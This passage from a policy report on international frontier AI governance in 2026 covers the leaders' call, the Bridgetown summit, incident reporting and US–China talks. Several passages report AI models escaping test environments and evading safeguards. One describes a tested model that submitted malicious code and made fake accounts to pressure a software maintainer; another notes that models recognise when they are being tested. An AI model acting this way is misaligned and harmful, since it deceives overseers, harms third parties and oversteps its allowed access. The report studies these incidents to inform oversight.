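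Also in July, staff of the leading AI companies published a joint statement. They believed that their companies were close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. According to The Decoder, the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the means to slow down if necessary, because every company and every country is under pressure not to do so alone. They did not ask for a pause. Fortune (2026) adds that they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The companies face the same problem as the states in the ten-state example when a lone defector can gain a competitive advantage.

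The warnings became more urgent in September. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that some of their models had broken out of test environments. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluation of models, more coordination between companies and cooperation between governments. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026).

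The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) names Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as supporters of a slowdown, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as opponents. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, while a company that is already ahead may lose little from a rule that also holds back its rivals. Coxon's statement is evidence of what some researchers believe, but weak evidence of how likely the disaster is. The escapes from test environments are stronger evidence for common rules because they happened, although they caused nothing close to a catastrophe.

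Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, welcomed Amodei's proposal but wrote in an open letter on 14 September that self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He wanted countries to make the frontier developers they host report serious incidents, and argued that no company should decide alone which risks the world must accept. Stubb and Støre published their call a week later.

### The leaders' call

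In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders start from recent cases in which AI systems got around a test's safeguards, exploited software weaknesses and entered real systems without permission. They then make three demands.

The first call is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The second is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The third is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models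 cross capability thresholds.

The leaders' demands weaken as they become more international. They ask companies to "develop" protocols but ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. They do not ask for a pause, a ban on any kind of model or a limit on compute, so their call is milder than what some company heads had requested nine days earlier.

Early reports differed on how many countries had signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. By 20 November, the total was 32 states plus the Commission (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety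 as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Those 32 states are about one in six UN members, and the call is still open for signature.

The first signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India had also not signed at the launch, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

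Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the leaders' call alongside the Nordic democracies, probably partly because the text is narrow. It refers only to international law in general, while Türk wanted governments to judge AI mainly by its effect on human rights, and Finlay's article proposes a safety baseline grounded in human rights law. A broader text might protect people from more kinds of harm, but some governments that accept testing for biological weapons would probably not accept outside scrutiny of how their police use AI.

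The call had political momentum for a while. Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026) reports that two days after the call's launch, Guterres warned competitors against "a race to the bottom on AI safety". During that year's high-level week of the General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway then made frontier AI safety its main priority for 2027, when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy.

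France produced a parallel text, the Paris Call, which companies could also sign. At a meeting on 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting models down. Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

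### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN jointly held the Bridgetown summit. The UN expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and experts from China, but more than 250 took part. The organisers left military uses of AI off the agenda, so the summit could not deal with AI in nuclear command. They also did not plan for a negotiated outcome.

Guterres said the world needed "a common foundation for AI safety". As allAfrica (2026) reports, he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had earlier described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries would use it to build their own safety systems, which makes it soft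 law.

The timetable is less clear than the headlines suggested, because Guterres asked states both to "begin discussions" on a framework and to develop one within a year, which would mean by November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and states had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. A year is long enough to agree on a list of principles but short for agreeing on tests, especially as Guterres named no body to draft them. The Dialogue meets about halfway through that year, but it was designed for discussion.

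The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finnish minister Lulu Ranne took this as backing for the Stubb–Støre call.

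The table compares the leaders' call with what Guterres asked for in Bridgetown.

| Element | Leaders' call | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Mandatory, as part of company protocols | Common approaches to testing |
| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators with sufficient access | Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models |
| Incident reporting | Serious safety incidents | Serious incidents and near misses |
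| Capability thresholds | States meet when models cross them | Not on his list |
| International body | To be explored | Independent oversight of unspecified form |
| Help with capacity | Expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | Support for every country, and a proposed global fund |

### Testing before release

Testing before release is the most familiar element, since the leading developers already do it. It can reveal, in time to add safeguards, that a model gives serious help with a weapon or can break into a bank. It matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

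The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory. Few of the signatories have a frontier developer on their territory, so their laws would apply mainly to models that foreign companies sell to their citizens. The EU's AI Act already works this way. It requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and report serious incidents, wherever they are based.

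Neither proposal defines "frontier model" or "deployment", and the lack of a definition for deployment may be the more serious gap. Developers often use a model internally well before they sell it. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke out of their test environments did so during testing, and the two companies found the weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models. A rule that applies only at release would come too late for such cases. The rule would also need to cover internal use, and probably the conditions under which companies carry out dangerous tests.

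Frequent new versions also make outside testing difficult. Anthropic assessed four of its most capable models between June and November 2026. If each outside evaluation took six weeks, one team would have needed 24 weeks, nearly the whole period, to evaluate this one company's models. Regulators could require full tests for new models and shorter ones for updates, but developers would then have a reason to call a new model an update. The proposals also do not explain what it means to fail a test. A developer could test a model thoroughly, publish alarming results and release the model the next day while still complying with the leaders' text.

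### Independent evaluation

Outside evaluators would check the developer's conclusions. They could work for a government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or for a private laboratory. A company about to sell a model has an incentive to interpret unclear results favourably, and results are often unclear, as Anthropic admitted about the biological risks of Mythos 5. A second opinion would also help foreign governments, which otherwise have to trust either the company or the country where it is based.

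The leaders want evaluators to be "qualified" and their access "sufficient", and the usefulness of an evaluation depends heavily on both. An evaluator who can only type questions into the finished product learns how well the safeguards work, while one who can switch them off learns what the model can do without them. An evaluator with access to training records may also be able to find out whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Each increase in access gives better evidence, but it also exposes more commercial secrets and increases the damage a leak could do.

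Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and common terms. Without them, two institutes can report very different results for the same model. Suppose a model succeeds at each of many hacking tasks in 20 per cent of attempts. One institute gives it a single attempt per task and reports a success rate of 20 per cent. Another gives it ten attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the second institute will report about 89 per cent. Ministers who read the two reports might reasonably conclude that one country had tested a much more dangerous system.

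If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to please them, as credit-rating agencies had with the banks whose mortgage securities they rated before 2008. Public institutes avoid that problem but need money and scarce staff. Neither proposal gives evaluators a veto, so a developer can release a model that an institute considers too dangerous unless national law prevents it.

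### Incident reporting and the British test of July 2026

Incident reporting is meant to stop the same failure from happening twice. Whoever discovers a serious failure would tell a national authority, which would tell its counterparts abroad. An incident in July 2026 shows what a duty to report could achieve and how hard it would be to write.

Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In October the institute published its study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form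 of dishonesty".

The institute had run the test and held the records. The maintainer could see the code and the accounts, but presumably not what was behind them. Other developers, testing institutes and governments depended on what the institute and Anthropic decided to tell them. The two detailed studies appeared about three months after the test, and there was no shared international duty to inform anyone sooner.

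Suppose states had agreed on a short notice, sent within 72 hours to the developer, anyone affected and a contact point in each participating country. The notice would not have prevented the incident, but other institutes running similar tests could have disconnected those tests from the internet in July, and maintainers of other software projects could have looked for similar accounts. A fuller report could have followed when the institute understood the cause.

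When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This was useful for other testers to know, because a warning in the instructions would have given them little protection. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is uncertain how much they had improved.

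There is some evidence that news of one incident leads developers to discover others. Anthropic found three breaches of its own when it checked its records after the attack on Hugging Face. A shared duty could prompt all developers to check their records, including those reluctant to learn of their own incidents.

The leaders' call might not have covered the British incident, because it asks for shared reports of "serious" safety incidents and a government could argue that an incident without harm was not serious. Guterres's request is better on this point because it includes near misses. Existing laws on AI incidents, such as the EU's AI Act and a California law that took effect in January 2026, require the developer to report. In the British incident a government institute was running the test, so minimum global rules would have to bind public testers as well.

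The proposals also leave open how much a report should reveal and whether the person who reports can be punished. A full description of a new attack would help criminals repeat it, so states might send a general warning to everyone and the technical details to a smaller group. Aviation offers a model for protecting people who report. Since 1976 the American space agency NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers and removed their names before passing on the lessons. People report more when they will not lose their licence for an honest report, but a reckless AI company should not escape liability simply by reporting first.

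### Thresholds and a body that can convene states

Under the leaders' call, states would meet when a model crosses a capability threshold. This would include other governments in decisions that a company and its home government now make by themselves. If states had agreed on a threshold for hacking ability, for example, European governments could have used a formal meeting in the spring to request early access to Mythos Preview for their banks.

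The leaders do not say which abilities should count or how high the thresholds should be. Anthropic's two levels for biological and chemical weapons show how much this matters, because all of the company's most capable recent models fell between them. If the lower level triggered a meeting, states would have had to meet for every new model and would soon have stopped sending senior officials, while the higher level would never have triggered a meeting. A useful threshold probably lies between the two, or depends on how much more a model can do than its predecessor.

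Someone also has to declare that a model has crossed the threshold. The developer knows first but has reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm customers and reveal its progress to rivals. An independent evaluator might disagree with the developer or with another evaluator. Time is also limited. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months, and governments need three months to meet and agree on a response, they have one to five months to apply it before anyone can download a similar model.

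The leaders want a new international institution to run the meetings, or at least want UN members to explore creating one. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states. It would be far weaker than a world regulator, because the leaders do not propose that it license developers, inspect them or stop a release. Its role in verification is also vague, since "enabling" verification could mean sending inspectors or only publishing methods that governments could choose to use.

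The AI body's power to convene would depend on who could call a meeting. The head of the World Health Organization can summon an emergency committee of experts within days, without asking member states to vote. If the AI body needed consensus to meet, a country hosting the developer in question could block the discussion. A meeting without power over the developer would still help, because small states would hear the evidence at the same time as large ones and could warn their banks and hospitals.

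The leaders' preference for existing mechanisms may be realistic. A network of government AI institutes has worked on joint testing since 2024. Its founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Kenya and Singapore, but China does not belong to it. The UN Panel and Dialogue include a far wider range of countries but have no laboratories. A body that combined the network's institutes with the UN's wider membership would be more useful than either, but harder to set up.

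### Countries without the means to test

Small states argue that common rules will leave them dependent on others unless they also get the means to apply those rules. Mottley told the summit that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people (谭 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Xinhua, in Chinese). Sebastian Bastian, a Bahamian minister, had similarly warned in September that access to AI will mean little without the capacity to use and sustain it (*Bastian* 2026, The Tribune).

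A government that has nobody who can critically read a 200-page evaluation of a new model has to accept the judgement of the developer or of a larger state, both of which may have their own interests. It may also be unable to notice an attack, let alone report one. According to World Bank figures cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. Even if they had a duty to report incidents, those countries would report none, and nobody could tell whether any had occurred.

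Local testing can also find faults that a laboratory in London or San Francisco would miss. In a brief released the day before the summit, the UN Panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, which an attacker anywhere could then use to get round it. Richer countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for these tests, just as the nine states in the earlier example gained by paying the tenth to join.

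Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Participants in Bridgetown wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Finlay's article proposes a trust fund, like the one for the UN's climate panel, to pay for poorer countries to attend the talks. It also suggests that small groups of countries run joint trials of AI systems under their regulators' supervision.

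Some of this money would do more for development than for safety. Shared chips help a country build and use AI, while a team that evaluates foreign models mainly needs trained people and access to the models from their developers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that in some ways AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety", yet he also wanted it to spread faster, especially in the global South. Faster spread would bring useful tools to more people in poorer countries and more customers to Microsoft, but it would also give those countries more systems to protect. A capacity fund that did not reserve a share for testing and incident response could leave these countries more exposed.

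Building a laboratory in every small state would be wasteful. Caribbean countries already share a public health agency and could share an AI testing centre in the same way. They could also rely on an evaluation from a country they trust, if the report used common terms and they could question the people who wrote it.

Mottley went further than the published proposals. According to allAfrica, she agreed that an AI company should be liable when its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to shut off the company's models in an emergency with a "kill switch". She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. The switch would work on a model that runs on the company's own computers, if the company cooperated. It would not stop an open-weight model on somebody's laptop or an agent that attacked the bank from another country. Liability would cover more cases in principle,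 but a Barbadian court would need some way to collect from a foreign company.

Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, is a small customer, so a developer could refuse its terms and lose almost no business. The same terms would be much harder to refuse if the whole Caribbean or the 32 signatories of the leaders' call adopted them together.

### Promises without penalties

The most common objection to these proposals is that they carry no penalties. A developer that refuses to admit evaluators breaks no rule under the leaders' call, and a government that signed the call can hide an incident without consequences. In Stanciuc's report, the French AI safety group CeSIA made the same complaint about the Paris Call, saying it "lacks teeth". In an account of Bridgetown carried by The Express Tribune, the news agency AFP considered international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the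 United States and China compete for the lead.

Events in 2026 support part of this objection. The New Delhi declaration had the most signatures and the support of both powers, but it contained no concrete commitments. The leaders' call is more specific, but fewer than half as many states support it, and neither power does. Adding penalties would probably reduce that number further.

But some elements need penalties less than others. A government benefits from the incident warnings it receives even if some other governments send none, and it loses little by sending its own. Common terms for test results help everyone who adopts them. Capacity funds depend more on donors than on courts. States could start on all three with the promises they have already made.

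Testing and independent evaluation are different because they take time and money while a developer's competitors move ahead. A company gains by skipping them, so voluntary compliance is unlikely to last. As a remedy, Macron argued in his message to the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to enter markets. The United States and Britain spread bank capital rules in roughly this way in the 1980s.

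The signatories of the leaders' call could try the same with AI. They include several rich countries and the European Commission, which oversees a market of about 450 million people, and a developer would be reluctant to give up these markets. But governments that shut out a leading model would deprive their own companies and hospitals of it, and they might back down before the developer did. A market rule would also cover only models offered for sale, not those a government trains for its own use. Outsiders would need technical means of verification even to know that such a model existed.

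## The United States and China: objections, conditions and national alternatives

Common rules for frontier AI models would cover very little without the United States and China. Neither government signed the September call, yet their stated positions are almost opposite. The American government rejects global governance of AI, while using its power over American developers in ways that affect everyone else. The Chinese government supports global governance through the UN but has been vague about what it would accept. In 2026 the two governments resumed formal talks about AI after a break of about two years.

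### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American position in New Delhi in February: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts bring bureaucracy and central control. In his view, a focus on speculative risks also protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He said the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

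Kratsios favoured rules for particular uses and industries, and he called policies that safeguard the public necessary for earning its trust. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out that the United States also signed the New Delhi declaration, although it had refused to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Signing required little of the United States, since the declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate.

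Donald Trump returned to the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He told the other leaders that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). He added that the United States would not allow attempts to control or suppress AI.

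Reports differ on whether Trump opposes all strict AI regulation or only "globalist" regulation. Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and Anadolu Ajansı reports the same word in Turkish. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) says he opposes "any form of robust regulation". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist regulation can still impose strict American rules. "Globalist" fits the record of 2026 better, because Trump's administration had forced two models off the market in June.

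### Sovereignty

Kratsios is right about much of AI policy. Utah can decide whether an AI system may prescribe acne cream, and a foreign committee would add little. But local rules do not protect a country from a model trained elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that a model from either San Francisco or Shenzhen "can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere". If sovereignty means that people should control the rules that affect them, Kenyans and Canadians have a claim to some influence over American models.

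Kratsios rejects "centralized control", a phrase that describes a world regulator much better than a common minimum standard. The United States has accepted a minimum standard before, when it joined the amended convention on protecting civil nuclear material, under which each state sets its own level of protection. A binding rule on AI would still limit what a later president could do, which is a real, if small, loss of sovereignty.

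### Bureaucracy and cost

Past agreements lend some support to Kratsios's objection about slowness. Basel III will have taken nearly twenty years to apply in full, and the Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex. An AI rule that took as long would describe models no longer in use. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of a treaty, but a weaker reason to reject incident warnings, which governments could start sending within weeks, or the opt-out procedure that quickly updated the world's health regulations.

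Whether rules protect big companies from smaller competitors depends on which companies they cover. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If an independent evaluation cost $10 million and these companies together released 50 frontier models a year, they would pay $500 million for evaluations, less than 0.1 per cent of that spending. Delays would probably cost them more than the fees. But $10 million could ruin a start-up with one modest model, so minimum rules that covered models far below the frontier would protect big companies from small ones, as Kratsios fears.

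Kratsios also compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades. Accidents caused much of the fear that held nuclear power back. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its reactors. Poor Soviet safety had helped to end the nuclear industry in a country that had no control over it. American AI companies could lose customers in the same way after a disaster with a foreign model.

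### The lead over China

The fear of falling behind China comes from Trump, not from the New Delhi speech. He said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). People who make this argument often add that China might sign an agreement and then cheat, which would shrink the American lead because American companies had kept their word.

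The most serious objection is that a state could secretly train a model, which would be hard to detect. This resembles the ten-state example, except that a state that breaks the agreement also gains a competitive advantage, so trust is not enough.

But some rules would not reduce the United States' lead. Better protection of models against theft would help preserve it, and an emergency hotline would not affect it. The United States has also slowed its own developers already, without getting anything from China in return. With a joint rule, it would at least be asking China to do the same.

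Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in May that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). That lead may not last. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 soon. If both are right, the American government has a reason to negotiate early, while it still has something to offer. A government that expects its lead to grow would wait.

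### Early access, export controls and bills

In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may go to other countries or to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

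Early access is therefore less voluntary than it looks. In May the American side said that "everything has been voluntary by the companies", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A company considering refusal now knows that the government can take its best product off the market.

People outside the government and the companies cannot easily tell what would trigger another withdrawal. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A published capability threshold would be easier for developers to plan around and for other governments to copy.

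Much of the rest depends on what companies promise. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code applies only to Microsoft, which can rewrite it.

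Congress may go further. By 4 December, its members had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. The table shows how they differ.

| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
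|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and a power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

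In several respects these proposals are stricter than anything the leaders' call asks of governments, but they would be slow to take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not feel most of its effects until mid-2028.

### Whether American control can replace a common floor

American control has a large advantage over the proposals of 2026 because it works on the companies that matter most. The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, while the signatories of the leaders' call can only ask it to delay one. Stopping a dangerous model at its source protects people in Lagos as well as in New York, without first negotiating with 193 governments.

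US controls on American models offer protection only as long as no one else has a similar model. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Even if the US government spends 30 days testing a new American model and insists on strong safeguards against hacking, criminals may get a comparable open-weight model without effective safeguards four to eight months after the release. The Commerce Department has no power over that model's publisher. US controls can therefore give defenders time, but they cannot set a minimum standard for everyone.

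The US government may also share that time unevenly. Export controls exist to serve American security and foreign policy, so officials have no duty to consider whether a German bank or a Kenyan hospital needs a model to find weaknesses in its own systems. The rollout of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, kept eurozone banks waiting for months. If attackers get a similar model from elsewhere, American controls can leave defenders abroad worse off than no controls would.

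By Kratsios's figures, a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Those users have no vote on American rules. Kratsios offered their governments what he called real AI sovereignty, in which they would buy American chips and models and run them at home under their own control. The offer came with new lending programmes, a scheme to include local companies, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help deploy the systems.

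The events of June make that offer less convincing. A decision in Washington could cut a government off overnight from a model hosted by an American company, with no right to an explanation, but could not cut it off from an open-weight model that it runs itself. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. American controls may therefore push some buyers towards models whose safeguards any user can remove.

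The American government could reduce these problems without joining a global regime. It could tell other governments when it restricts a model and roughly why, share its test results with trusted foreign institutes, and let foreign banks and hospitals apply for early access. Other countries would still depend on American goodwill, and a later administration could end these measures.

### Chinese proposals and Chinese rules

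China wants AI to be governed mainly through the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested basing it in Shanghai. GDN Online reports that Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. The Chinese plan gives much more attention to sharing technology and helping poorer countries use AI than to who would inspect Chinese laboratories.

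China's emphasis on development wins it support. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. In July 2026 China hosted an APEC forum in Chengdu whose closing statement (APEC, 2026) encouraged cooperation in four areas, the first of which was secure development.

China has had binding domestic rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95 per cent of them. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content.

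China requires a kind of testing before release, which US federal law does not. But much of the testing covers political and illegal content, and the 2023 rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a dangerous model in internal use. The leaders' call might not cover it either. Official guidance from 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

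Critics doubt China's motives because a country that is behind in AI has much to gain from rules that slow the leader. Calling for equal access to AI is also a way to attack American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. And China gives up little by supporting the UN as long as the UN has no power over developers. Human rights groups also worry that governments could use a global standard for "safe" content to justify censorship.

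A commitment made out of self-interest can still benefit others. The United States and Britain promoted bank capital rules in 1987 partly to protect their own banks, and other countries benefited too. A better test of China's intentions would be whether it lets outside evaluators examine its most capable models and reports serious incidents to other governments. Joining the September call did not commit China to either.

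### Why China stayed out of the September call

The Chinese government does not appear to have explained publicly why it did not sign, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork. It had no obvious objection to the part of the text about institutions, which asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms. Independent evaluation was probably harder to accept, because it could give foreigners access to Chinese models and their developers' secrets. China also may not have wanted to sign a text that European leaders had already written, since it prefers to negotiate at the UN.

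The timing was also awkward for China. Chinese and American officials discussed AI in New York the weekend before the call appeared on Monday, 21 September, and Xi arrived in the United States two days later for a summit with Trump. Signing a document at odds with the American position would have complicated the visit for little gain. But China had still not signed in late November, so the visit can explain only part of its reluctance.

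### Talks between the two governments

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under Joe Biden. The Carnegie Endowment judges that the talks made no meaningful progress, and Geopolitechs describes them as more of a "setting up the table" meeting. The statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed six months later, so the talks may have helped. Direct contact on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

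Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume their governments' dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The aim is narrow but sensible, since neither government wants terrorists or criminal gangs to have the best models. But the protocol would be hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' practice of publishing their models for anyone to download.

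The preparations showed how differently the two sides saw the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the American government issued no matching statement. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Quartz (2026), China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Yet the American side put the Treasury in charge. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, observed that China had not set out a clear public agenda and so was leaving much of the agenda to the Americans. The centre feared that rivalry between the two countries would overshadow their shared risks.

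*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Bessent signalled before the September meeting that the United States was open to discussing those risks. Bessent then met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and called the talks on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

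Washington made the most concrete proposal, an emergency hotline for AI, according to a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo relayed in *Bessent says a U.S.-China AI dialogue framework is now on paper* (Mark, 2026). If an AI agent running on Chinese computers attacked an American bank, for example, the Americans could use the hotline to ask whether the Chinese government was responsible, and the Chinese could shut the agent down. The hotline would need no inspectors, and neither side would have to give up its technological position. Its weakness is that a government behind an attack could deny responsibility.

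On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue. It is unclear whether he meant anything beyond the process begun in September. Discussing AI as part of trade talks guarantees regular meetings with senior officials, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could then interrupt work on safety.

None of this sets a common minimum standard. An agreement between two governments would give the others no say, though it could still protect them. If the United States and China both kept their most dangerous models from criminals, banks in every country would be safer. Bessent's willingness to negotiate suggests that the American government objects less to international commitments themselves than to having to accept them from a large group.

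### What Shenzhen produced

Carney met Xi on 17 November, two days before the APEC leaders gathered. According to the Canadian government's summary of the meeting, reported by EconoTimes, both leaders recognised AI's potential and risks and supported developing it safely through international cooperation. Canada was much more specific about trade than about the promised cooperation on AI governance. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney advances Canada’s strategic partnership with China* (2026) announces tariff relief on about $400 million of exports, including $116 million of frozen pork, and a trade mission in 2027. But the meeting shows that Xi was willing to discuss AI governance with a government that had signed the leaders' call.

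When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither leader moved visibly towards the other's position on global rules. They also held a three-way summit with Vladimir Putin that day. Castillo and Kurtenbach report that it overshadowed the APEC meeting and was expected to cover nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East.

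APEC leaders adopted a general outlook, the *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook*, and a separate *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), both published by Xinhua. Because APEC works without binding rules, neither document obliges a member to test a model or report an incident.

### British plans and European dependence

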